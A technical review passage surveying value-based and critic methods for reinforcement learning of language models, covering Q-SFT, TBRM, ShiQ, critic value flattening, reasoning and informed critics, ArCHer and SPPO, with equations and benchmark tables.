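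$$\Big(R - \bar V(s_t) - \sum_{l \ge t} \log \pi_\theta(a_l \mid s_l)\Big)^2$$

It contains no value from a later position. Guo and colleagues train on both losses together, so their method bootstraps in part.

The experiments covered three kinds of short text: sentences that follow logically from a given sentence, attacks that fool a classifier, and prompts that steer another model towards a topic. The method did better than earlier reinforcement learning methods on all three, though the comparison predates GRPO. It could also train a text generator from scratch with results close to those of supervised training, which policy gradients usually could not do.

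Q-SFT stores values in the probabilities in a different way, without the KL identity. It assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and turns Q-learning into a weighted form of the cross-entropy loss used in supervised training. For each recorded token a, it maximizes

$$w \log p_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-w}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{b \neq a} \log p_\theta(b \mid s)$$

with the weight

$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{\bar p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a' \mid s')}$$

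Here |𝒜| is the vocabulary size, p̄ comes from a target network and π_data is the probability of a token in the stored text. Suppose a token follows a prefix 40% of the time and has a value of 0.5. Training moves its probability to about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and dividing by 0.4 recovers the value. The rest of the weight spreads evenly over the other tokens. Hong and colleagues prove that for every token with a non-negligible value, the learned probability is at least Q* × π_data and at most Q*, the token's value.

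The network can therefore start from its pretrained probabilities and needs no new head. But w is still a bootstrapped target that includes a maximum and is computed at every token, so each estimate still depends on later ones. Rare tokens also look like a weak point. If a leftover weight of 0.5 is spread over 50,000 tokens, each gets a probability of about 0.00001. If one of those tokens has a probability of one in a hundred million in the data, the ratio in the formula for w is 1,000, although no true value exceeds 1. An implementation has to keep such tokens out of the maximum.

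Hong and colleagues tested Q-SFT on language games, dialogue, navigation and robot control. These tasks involve many turns rather than long continuous answers. Q-SFT also learns from stored data, whereas PPO and GRPO normally need fresh outputs. The results therefore do not show whether Q-SFT would beat either of them on long reasoning.

Brown and colleagues made the opposite choice and kept a randomly initialized value head. They define the action value as

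$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

and train it by squared error towards targets that depend on λ. One loss thus trains the policy and the value head together. Like PPO, the method bootstraps whenever λ is below 1, and it learns from fresh outputs.

Their analysis shows that, with exact minimization, each update equals that of a modified PPO that penalizes distance from both the reference model and the previous policy. The second penalty has weight β(1 − α)/α, where α is how far the targets move from the old estimates towards the new ones. The experiments set α to 1, which removes this penalty, but in practice a limited number of gradient steps still keeps each new policy near the old one.

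With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method matched PPO's reward on summaries of Reddit posts and single dialogue replies, although it sometimes lagged slightly on dialogue. GPT-4o mini rated its outputs above PPO's at every penalty strength, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the margins of error were wide. Brown and colleagues did not compare it with GRPO. Varying λ suggested that some bootstrapping helped.

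These results weaken the case against value heads, at least for short outputs, where a head with random weights did no visible harm. ByteDance's experiments with long reasoning also weaken it, because training the critic first prevented the collapse without removing the value head.

### One equation per answer

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, train on the summed identity directly. (They are a different group from the ByteDance researchers.) For each answer, their method, TBRM, minimizes

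$$\Big(V_\theta(x) - \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) computes V_θ(x), the value of the prompt, from the logits at the first token. It has no separate critic, target network or clipping, and can learn from one answer per prompt. It does not bootstrap, because the loss contains no value from any later prefix.

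TBRM sends gradients through every estimate in the equation. Doing the same made the translation critic of Bahdanau and colleagues unreliable, but the danger is smaller in TBRM because every equation contains an observed reward and only one value.

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.002, so R/β is 500 for a correct answer with a reward of 1. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the exact solution doubles the probability of each correct answer and divides the probability of each wrong one by more than 10²⁰⁰. The KL penalty is therefore too weak to preserve wrong answers, and real training stops long before it reaches this solution.

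Two Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on about 17,400 competition problems, with answers of at most 2,048 tokens. The table shows their average scores across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Answers per prompt | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
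| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With equal numbers of answers, TBRM beat PPO and GRPO at both model sizes, but only by about one point each time, and three of the six benchmarks used a single answer per problem. TBRM's advantage in memory and time is clearer. With one answer per prompt, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5% less time.

In a separate run with a prompt that encouraged longer reasoning, answers grew longer as training went on. The measurements left out answers that hit the length limit, because such answers are often repetitive or incomplete. The measurements therefore cannot show whether degenerate output became more common.

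The loss's gradient multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability in an answer by the same number, the answer's remaining error. A sign error therefore gets the same weight as the correct steps before it, as in GRPO. Yuan and colleagues' argument that the learning procedure provably takes care of credit assignment holds for the exact solution, where the identity fixes each token's log ratio, but not for a single update.

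TBRM provably approaches the best policy even when the answers come from another model, if the network can represent the optimal values and the data cover what the policy might write. The guarantee weakens as answers get longer. Other things being equal, answers ten times as long require about a thousand times as many samples for the same bound on the sampling error. The experiments used answers from the current policy, so they did not test the claim about answers from another model.

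TBRM updates the value and the policy together, whereas Guo's method freezes the value while it updates the policy. Yuan and colleagues show why this can matter with a choice between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0. TBRM finds the best policy, but an algorithm that holds the old value fixed during each update gets stuck on a poor one, because the best policy fits the equation badly until the value changes too.

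The one remaining value, V(x), can also be removed, because two answers to the same prompt share it and subtracting one equation from the other cancels it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, relies on this cancellation. Lianfa Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, applied it to groups of answers to the same prompt by subtracting the average error of the other answers from each answer's error. Between 80% and 99% of the loss then contains no value estimate.

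Li tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The share of puzzles solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%, compared with 74% for ordinary leave-one-out training and 76% for supervised training. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 55% to 56%, but it reached 64% when Li also reused failed attempts by changing the target to the number the model had reached.

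### An equation at every prefix

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, recover some of the lost credit information by applying the sum from every position to the end:

$$\sum_t \Big(R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge t} \mid s_t)} - \beta\,\big(v_\theta(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here y_{≥t} is the answer from token t onward, and v is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a model's logits. A 1,000-token answer gives 1,000 equations, each with the observed reward and the value of one prefix. Subtracting neighbouring equations gives the identity for a single token, so the loss constrains how credit divides among the tokens even though the method does not bootstrap.

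Pretraining gives useful probabilities, but the logits are not ready-made values because they include an arbitrary offset, which subtracting v_ref removes. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same two probabilities as logits of 12 and 10, but v is 2.1 in the first case and 12.1 in the second. Supervised training does not constrain this offset, so it can vary from prefix to prefix. A loss that treats the raw logits as Q-values starts by correcting the offsets, even when every reward is zero and the model should not change. Clavier and colleagues found that this can push the policy away from the reference model for no benefit. With v_ref subtracted, the loss starts at zero if there are no rewards. TBRM leaves the offset in, but only at the prompt, where it probably matters little compared with an R/β of 500.

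Late tokens could dominate the updates on long outputs, because the last token of a 1,000-token answer appears in all 1,000 squared terms of the loss and the first token appears in only one. Clavier and colleagues tested the method on assistant replies and function calls, where this imbalance would matter less.

ShiQ was tested on models with 7 billion parameters that learned from stored data. On assistant replies, it reached about the same reward as contrastive policy gradient, which compares two answers to a prompt, but ShiQ did not need pairs. DPO reached a lower reward. On function calls over several turns, ShiQ did better than both because its equations can use a reward at the turn where it occurs. ShiQ was compared only with other methods for stored data, so it is unknown whether it would beat PPO or GRPO.

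The identity also works in the other direction, from values to a policy. Because the probabilities of all complete answers add up to 1, the optimal value of a prefix is

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big]$$

where the average covers the reference model's own continuations. At β = 0.1, a prefix from which that model succeeds 1% of the time has an optimal value of 0.54, and one with a 50% success rate has a value of 0.93. The reference model is fixed, so finished answers can supply the training targets and nothing has to bootstrap. When rewards can take many values, their average is not enough to calculate V*, and a critic has to learn their distribution.

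*Q♯* (2025) takes this distributional approach. On synthetic and mathematical tasks, it reached higher accuracy than earlier value-based methods and stayed closer to the reference model. It also corrected shortcuts that the model had learned in pretraining. These results don't show how it compares with PPO and GRPO, or how it behaves on answers of many thousands of tokens.

### When every step has the same value

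Dropping the value head does not guarantee useful values. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a case in which bootstrapped logits stopped distinguishing valid steps from invalid ones. A small one-layer transformer had to write a path from a start node to a target in a 100-node network, using only existing links. The paper also used Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with the same structure.

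They compared policy gradients with Q-learning that treats the logits as Q-values, uses an ordinary maximum and has no KL penalty. With policy gradients, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but kept losing variety, until it wrote just one path for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs also fell. All valid next nodes earn the same reward, but a node that the model happens to pick more often gets more updates, so the model then picks it even more often. A KL penalty preserved variety but lowered training accuracy.

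Q-learning failed completely when the only reward was 1 for a finished valid path. Accuracy fell almost to zero, even on the training pairs. To see why, suppose the valid route to target T runs from A through B and C, and 60% of the sampled paths that end with the step from C to T are valid. That last step then has a value of 0.6. An earlier step earns nothing itself, so its target is the best value at the node it leads to:

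- The valid step from A to B is worth at least 0.6, because C comes next.
- An invalid jump from A straight to C is also worth at least 0.6.
- A step into a dead end is worth at least 0.6 too, because the maximum includes an invalid jump from there to C.

The only stable solution gives all these steps the same value. A path with an invalid jump earns no reward, but this shows up only at the last step. By then the network's logits depend almost entirely on the current node and the target, so its estimate averages over valid and invalid routes.

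Wang and colleagues assume this dependence in their proof, and the attention patterns of their trained models support it. A network whose value estimates depended on the whole path could assign zero to any path with an invalid jump. The collapse is therefore a risk for models whose estimates don't reflect earlier mistakes, and does not show that outcome rewards always ruin Q-learning.

Process rewards, which score individual steps, fixed the problem. The model got 1 for reaching the target, whatever had come before, and lost 1 for each invalid step. Both rewards depend only on things the network represents: the current node, the next node and the target. The values then converge to these numbers for steps that do not themselves reach the target:

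| | Next node can lead to the target | Next node cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid step | 0 | −1 |

All the useful steps have the same value, 1, so training does not push the model to drop any of them, and its paths stayed varied. Accuracy on new pairs was clearly higher than with policy gradients, and training on paths from the original model worked about as well as training on fresh ones.

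However, Q-learning had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained with a reward for each step, while the policy gradients were trained only on the final result. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from this extra information. The small gaps between values also make bad steps more likely when the model samples. At the usual temperature, a step worth 1 is only 2.7 times as likely as a step worth 0, so the model needs a lower temperature to avoid bad steps reliably. The remedy also requires checking every step, which is easy in a network with known links but much harder in a long mathematical argument.

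## What critics miss inside a long answer, 2026

In the VinePPO experiments, PPO's critic ranked possible next steps little better than chance for most of training, even though it was trained with λ = 1, without bootstrapping. In 2026, several groups examined critics' value estimates within longer answers and found the same weakness, but they disagreed about its cause.

### Jumping values and flat predictions

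Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set γ and λ to 1 and used no KL penalty. They trained the critic alone for 20 batches before updating the policy.

They estimated the true values by sampling many continuations from the same point in an answer, as in the VinePPO experiments. They used 64 answers and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 evenly spaced points. The estimates are accurate to within about 0.06 at worst.

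The chance of success often jumped between neighbouring points in an answer while the critic's predictions hardly moved, and sometimes the predictions moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening and found it throughout training, in both correct and incorrect answers. Over time, the critic's predictions separated successful answers from failed ones better but varied less within each answer.

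In *TPPO* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues measured how often the critic's prediction moves in the same direction as the chance of success. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and compared neighbouring points in 512 answers at each of five stages of training. PPO's critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, while random guessing would score 50%. In one answer, the model wrongly concluded that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

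At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value, so the advantages of neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in value:

$$\hat{A}_t - \hat{A}_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

At λ = 1, a critic that predicts nearly the same value throughout an answer gives every token nearly the same advantage. PPO then works much like a critic-free method with a learned estimate of how hard the problem is. This removes most of the benefit of having a critic, but it does not bias the updates, so a flat critic alone should not ruin the policy. At a lower λ, a flat critic would also bias the updates.

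Flattening also occurs outside language. Li and colleagues trained a critic on FrozenLake, a simulated maze in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. When they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's value estimates became smoother across the maze and less accurate. This is weak evidence about what causes flattening, because a larger maze probably also gives the critic fewer visits to each cell and fewer successes to learn from.

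### One outcome for every token

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. At λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. Let v_t be the prediction at token t and v̄ the average prediction over the answer's T tokens. Each error then splits into two parts:

$$v_t - R = (v_t - \bar v) + (\bar v - R)$$

Squaring this gives a cross term, 2(v_t − v̄)(v̄ − R). It adds up to zero over the answer because deviations from an average cancel. That leaves

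$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so for a given average, any difference between the predictions at different tokens raises the loss. Li and colleagues call this an implicit variance penalty.

The equation is correct, but it does not imply that a flat critic has the lowest loss. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and by the midpoint half of its attempts have a 90% chance of success and the rest have a 10% chance. An accurate critic and a flat critic both predict 0.5 at the start. At the midpoint, the accurate critic predicts 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the attempt, while the flat critic still predicts 0.5.

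| Final result | Share of attempts | Accurate critic: error of the average | Accurate critic: variance | Accurate critic: loss | Flat critic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the midpoint suggested | 90% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| The opposite | 10% | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The variance costs the accurate critic 0.04, but its better average saves 0.12. The same holds for any prefix s. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, split the expected squared error over all continuations of a prefix, where V^π is the true value:

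$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V(s))^2\big] = \text{Var}(R \mid s) + \big(V(s) - V^\pi(s)\big)^2$$

The critic cannot change the first term, so its best prediction is always the true value, including any jumps. The variance penalty would do no harm with unlimited data and a network that could represent any function. It can flatten predictions only when the critic fits the values imperfectly.

A critic is likely to fit imperfectly because a 2,000-token answer adds 2,000 squared errors to the loss but only one independent outcome. On a limited set of answers, a critic could bring the loss close to zero by memorizing each answer's outcome and predicting it at almost all of its tokens, which would make its predictions nearly flat across the answer.

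Random outcomes also make small errors hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared size of the value head's gradient is proportional to the sum of the two terms above. If the true value is 0.55 and the critic predicts 0.5, the critic's squared error contributes 0.0025 and the variance of the outcome contributes 0.2475, which is 99 times as much. This fits the large gradients they found on problems with variable rewards, a pattern that grew stronger later in training. The noise averages out over enough answers, but the critic needs more answers to learn smaller differences between steps.

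### Nearly identical neighbours

The second cause that Li and colleagues propose is the similarity of neighbouring prefixes, which differ by a single token. If h_t is the critic's internal representation at token t, the gradient for the weights of the value head is

$$2\,(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

Neighbouring tokens have similar representations. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1, the factor in brackets has the same sign throughout an answer, so a correct answer pushes every prediction up and a wrong one pushes every prediction down. Li and colleagues confirmed that gradients within an answer are closely aligned, and less so for tokens further apart. Training on every token therefore repeats almost the same update many times. This does little harm where the true value is steady, but it blurs the predictions where the true value jumps.

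The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic on only three positions in each answer, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still predicts a value for every token, and the policy's training does not change.

The error in the critic's values, measured relative to each answer's average, fell by 36% at the first position, 11% at the second and 21% at the third. These are the positions on which the critic trained, so the figures may overstate the improvement elsewhere. The policy also improved on seven mathematics tests:

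| Positions that train the critic | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Every token (ordinary PPO) | 37.60 |
| Three random positions | 36.59 |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.65 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, without the late position | 44.10 |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, with the late position | 45.57 |

Using four or eight positions kept most of the gain, while using 16 or 64 lost most of it. With the late position, repetition fell from 18.33% to 1.12%. This suggests that a critic with too little training on the ends of long answers can contribute to repetition even at λ = 1, though it is only one comparison.

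The two proposed causes don't explain the table well, because three random positions should also weaken both effects. With three positions, the expected variance term is two-thirds of its full size, so the penalty shrinks at least as much as it would with 16. Random positions are also usually far apart, with the closest two of three about 250 tokens apart on average in a 2,000-token answer. Yet random placement did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues note considerable variation between runs in their test of the number of positions, so chance may account for some of these differences.

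### Values as a running sum

An ordinary critic computes the value of each prefix separately. Wang and colleagues instead make it predict how much each new token changes the value. They start from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability. For a 0-or-1 reward,

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

where logit V is the logarithm of the odds, V/(1 − V). If a prefix has a value of 0.5, the odds of success are 1 to 1. If the next token is three times as common in attempts that succeed as in attempts that fail, the odds become 3 to 1 and the value rises to 0.75. A token that is equally common in both leaves the value alone.

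The critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It trains on final outcomes with a cross-entropy loss, so it needs no extra continuations or labels for individual steps. Each token's number affects every later value in the answer and receives a training signal from all of them.

To test the critic separately from its effect on the policy, Wang and colleagues froze a policy and trained three critics on its answers. Two were ordinary critics, one trained with squared error and the other with cross-entropy, and they predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% and 50.7% of the time. The running-sum critic did slightly better, at 52.7%, or 53.9% when they counted only changes larger than the measurement noise.

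When the policy trained too, the running-sum critic beat PPO's critic by 4 to 7 points on this measure from the second stage onwards. The sign of its advantages also agreed with the repeated continuations 15 to 20 points more often, but this is weaker evidence of good credit assignment than it seems. At λ = 1, any prediction between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage to a correct answer and a negative one to a wrong answer. The running-sum critic's predictions always stay in that range, while those of PPO's ordinary value head can fall outside it.

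With the new critic, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6% on mathematics, compared with 34.6% under PPO. The loss function accounts for part of this gain. Switching the ordinary critic to cross-entropy helped somewhat, and training the running-sum critic with squared error made the policy deteriorate early. The accuracy gain is also large for such a small gain in tracking, so the new critic may help in ways that the direction test does not measure.

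### Do critics need to reason?

Shan and colleagues gave a different explanation in April 2026. They argue that an ordinary critic may be unable to represent the values at all, because it has to produce each one in a single pass through the network.

The first experiment tested whether larger critics do better. Critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict the success of a frozen policy, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base. Each size was trained ten times with different random seeds. The test covered 14,190 partial answers to 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations from each partial answer. The average error was about the same at every size, and the results varied sharply between seeds.

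The theoretical argument comes from computational complexity. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, the problems it can solve in one pass all belong to a class called TC⁰. The larger class P contains every problem a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input size. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰.

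Han Zhong, one of the researchers, had earlier shown with Guhao Feng that computing the optimal value in some decision processes is as hard as any problem in P. If TC⁰ and P differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can compute those values for inputs of every length. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit if the text can grow with the problem.

The intuition is plausible for mathematics, where a policy may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem and the critic has to predict in one pass whether it will succeed. But the theorem is a worst-case result about specially constructed tasks, and it does not show that typical mathematics answers are equally hard. It also concerns exact optimal values, whereas PPO only needs approximate values for the current policy. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires reasoning that can grow with the problem,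 while a practical critic has a fixed limit.

The critic in Generative Actor-Critic writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. It scores the answer about once every 120 tokens. It first learns to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning, which rewards it more the closer its prediction is to the observed outcome.

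GPT-5 itself was a poor critic, with a squared error of 0.129, because it had no information about what this particular policy could do. The trained reasoning critic had an error of about 0.05, and an ordinary critic had 0.067. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, which differed from the training problems, the reasoning critic halved the error, from 0.052 to 0.025. Its error also fell steadily with model size and varied less between seeds. Since the reasoning critic was trained on the same kind of noisy outcomes, noise alone cannot explain why ordinary critics failed to improve with size.

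Shan and colleagues also tested whether each critic could pick the best of several possible next passages:

| Number of candidates | Random choice (%) | Ordinary critic (%) | Reasoning critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The reasoning critic had a modest effect on the policy, which averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, while three runs with an ordinary pre-trained critic scored 50.4%, 50.9% and 51.2%. The reasoning critic was run only once, and each of its training iterations took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO's.

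### Showing the critic the solution

Another way to make the critic's task easier is to give it information that the policy cannot see. Bahdanau and colleagues did this with reference translations in 2016, and Venkatraman and colleagues applied the idea to language-model reasoning in August 2026. At λ = 1, the extra information does not bias the updates as long as it does not depend on the token being evaluated. Reference solutions, other answers to the same prompt, and the rewards for those answers all meet this condition. The later part of the current answer does not, because the token affects what follows it.

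They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task:

- In Reasoning Gym, a collection of short puzzles, the critic saw the correct answer.
- In CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's input or output, it saw three other attempts and their rewards.
- In Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn, it saw the solved grid.

The informed critic gave the highest reward in every setting. An ordinary critic beat the average of the group's rewards on Reasoning Gym but fell behind it on CodeIO and Sudoku. The extra information helped most in Sudoku, where a whole game could take 32,768 tokens. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the remaining puzzle to judge a move.

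Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a safeguard, called TETHER, that needs no reference solution. Its baseline is a mixture:

$$b_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

Here R̄_others is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the trainer adjusts it towards the value that would have made the mixture predict the rewards best. The mixture beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, though it trailed the group average on Sudoku. ρ also ended up largest on Sudoku, even though the ordinary critic had done worst there. The researchers suspect that a poor critic early in training sets the policy back, and that the damage persists after the critic improves.

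In September, Liang and colleagues gave the critic two other answers to the same problem, one labelled correct and one labelled incorrect. If no other attempt had succeeded, they gave it two wrong attempts and the correct final answer. With this information, a critic with 0.6 billion parameters explained 65.5% of the variance in its training targets, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary critic with 4 billion. The full-sized critic given this information also tracked changes within answers somewhat better. For the most common kinds of reasoning step, its predicted changes had a correlation of about 0.2 with the true changes, while the correlation for PPO's critic was nearly zero.

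Strictly speaking, ordinary critics do not lack information, although Liang and colleagues conclude that they do. The policy writes each attempt independently, so once the prompt and the partial answer are known, other attempts add no information about how this one will end. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, make the same point about reference answers, which the problem already determines. A perfect critic would gain nothing from either, but they save a real critic some of the work of solving the problem and estimating the policy's current ability.

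The gain depends on what extra information the critic receives. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, Liang and colleagues' method averaged 50.3% on five mathematics tests. The average fell to 45.6% when the critic received only the correct final answer, and to 44.1% when it received the other attempts without labels. PPO scored 43.5%.

Giving the critic extra information can also speed up overfitting. When Qi and colleagues trained on only 1,460 problems, giving the critic the reference answers made the training reward rise faster, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then fell. With about 40,300 problems, the reference answers improved accuracy on new problems as well.

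### Which explanation fits best

Qi and colleagues blame the usual training recipe more than the critic. They kept a critic that predicts in a single pass, limited its values to the possible range of rewards and trained it on final outcomes. They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, because rescaling turns small errors into large updates once the policy has almost nothing left to learn. They trained the policy with a length-dependent λ like VAPO's.

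Qi and colleagues' method consistently beat a strong critic-based baseline in mathematics experiments with models of up to 30 billion parameters. With one answer per prompt, it matched or beat a critic-free method that used 16 per prompt and the same total number of answers. An ordinary critic can therefore support stable training. But Qi and colleagues did not compare the critic's values with results from repeated continuations, so the values may still have been flat within each answer.

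Four of the other methods have results for policies with 8 billion parameters. The groups used different problems and tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Change to the critic | PPO with an ordinary critic (%) | PPO with the changed critic (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training positions (Li and colleagues) | 48.5 | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Running sum (Wang and colleagues) | 37.5 | 45.9 | 38.5 |
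| Labelled attempts (Liang and colleagues) | 47.9 | 51.6 | 48.3 |
| Written reasoning (Shan and colleagues) | 50.4 | 51.9 | 50.2 |

PPO with an ordinary critic scores within about a point of GRPO in every row, as expected if the critic hardly distinguishes between tokens. All four changes raised accuracy.

Limited expressive power cannot be the whole explanation, because two changes improved the critic without overcoming that limit. Training on fewer positions does not change the network's architecture, and the running sum stays within the theoretical limit because adding up a list of numbers is itself a problem in TC⁰. The usual way of training the critic must therefore be part of the problem.

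A weaker form of Shan and colleagues' argument remains convincing. Critics improved when they could work through the problem in writing or see how other attempts had ended, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in solving the problem. None of these groups compared sparse training, running sums and written reasoning on the same partial answers, so the relative importance of the causes is still unclear. Even the improved single-pass critics tracked changes poorly. The running-sum critic got the direction of a change right only slightly more than half the time.

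## Valuing turns or whole answers instead of tokens, 2024 to 2026

Other researchers group tokens into larger decisions instead of improving critics that value every token. An agent that takes 20 turns of 500 tokens each makes 10,000 decisions if each token counts as one, but only 20 if each turn does. If the critic bootstraps once per turn, and the error at each bootstrapping step is the same size, the maximum accumulated error is 500 times smaller than with one-step token targets.

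The observed final reward also has more direct weight at early turns when λ applies once per turn instead of once per token. With λ = 0.95 and 20 turns, its direct weight at the first turn is 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38.

Treating a whole turn as one action removes the ability to credit its tokens separately. If every token in a turn gets the same advantage, one badly chosen word in a search query makes the whole query less likely, including its good parts. There are also too many possible actions to compare. A Q head can score all 50,000 or so next tokens at once, but there are about 10²³⁴⁹ sequences of 500 tokens, and no critic can search them for the maximum that Q-learning needs.

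### A turn-level critic over a token-level policy

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, avoided this search by having the policy propose the actions. Some earlier methods had taken the best of several replies from a frozen language model, which slowed the agent's improvement. ArCHer instead estimates the value of the agent's current behaviour. It trains two language models as critics, one for the value of a complete reply a and one for the value of the conversation s before it:

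$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \bar V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\bar Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies, and s′ includes the user's or tool's response. The average covers new replies from the current policy, so the critics can still learn from conversations that older policies produced.

The policy still writes token by token. It writes a reply to a stored conversation, the critics estimate the reply's advantage, Q − V, and REINFORCE weights the update for every token in the reply by that value. This step needs no interaction with a user or website. Because these updates are noisy for long replies, Zhou and colleagues add a baseline that predicts the advantage from a partial reply. They train it by Monte Carlo regression, which avoids bootstrapping from token to token.

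ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as PPO and ended with better results than earlier off-policy methods. Implicit language Q-learning took more than 10 days to converge on one task, while supervised training on the better episodes took less than a day. A later version of *ArCHer* attributes this slowness to the long chain of tokens and adds that errors compound along it.

The hundredfold gain reflects data reuse as well as turn-level values. PPO discards each batch after use, while ArCHer reuses all its data, which would save many samples even with a token-level critic. ArCHer's policy also depends heavily on its critics, because it learns from their estimates and never directly from the observed return. If the critics overrate a reply, training makes that reply more likely until new conversations correct the estimate. Zhou and colleagues warn that optimizing a policy this way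 on stored data alone often leads to severe overestimation.

### One decision per answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, treated a complete mathematics answer as a single action. Their critic reads only the prompt x and predicts the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token of the answer then gets the same advantage:

$$\hat A = R - V(x)$$

The critic learns from final outcomes with a cross-entropy loss, so its estimates don't build on one another. Like critic-free methods, the method gives a whole answer one advantage, but its baseline is a learned prediction instead of the average reward of other answers. It therefore needs only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO used eight in these experiments.

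The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.6 |

SPPO is only slightly more accurate than GRPO, but it reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast. The smaller critic cut memory use by 12.8%.

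A shorter chain of estimates cannot explain SPPO's lead over PPO, because PPO ran with λ = 1 and did not bootstrap either. Wang and colleagues blame PPO's token-level critic. Its predictions for right and wrong answers overlapped until the last few tokens and then separated, so the advantages of correct answers vanished near the end. But advantages should shrink there even with a perfect critic, because the outcome is almost settled by then. The earlier overlap looks like the value flattening found in other PPO critics. That flattening makes PPO behave much like SPPO and should not ruin the policy.

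However, Wang and colleagues stopped two of the PPO runs after 500 steps because performance had collapsed. One of those runs trained the critic with cross-entropy, the loss function SPPO uses, so that loss function alone does not prevent collapse. The comparison did not include PPO with a pre-trained critic, the remedy that had worked in 2025.

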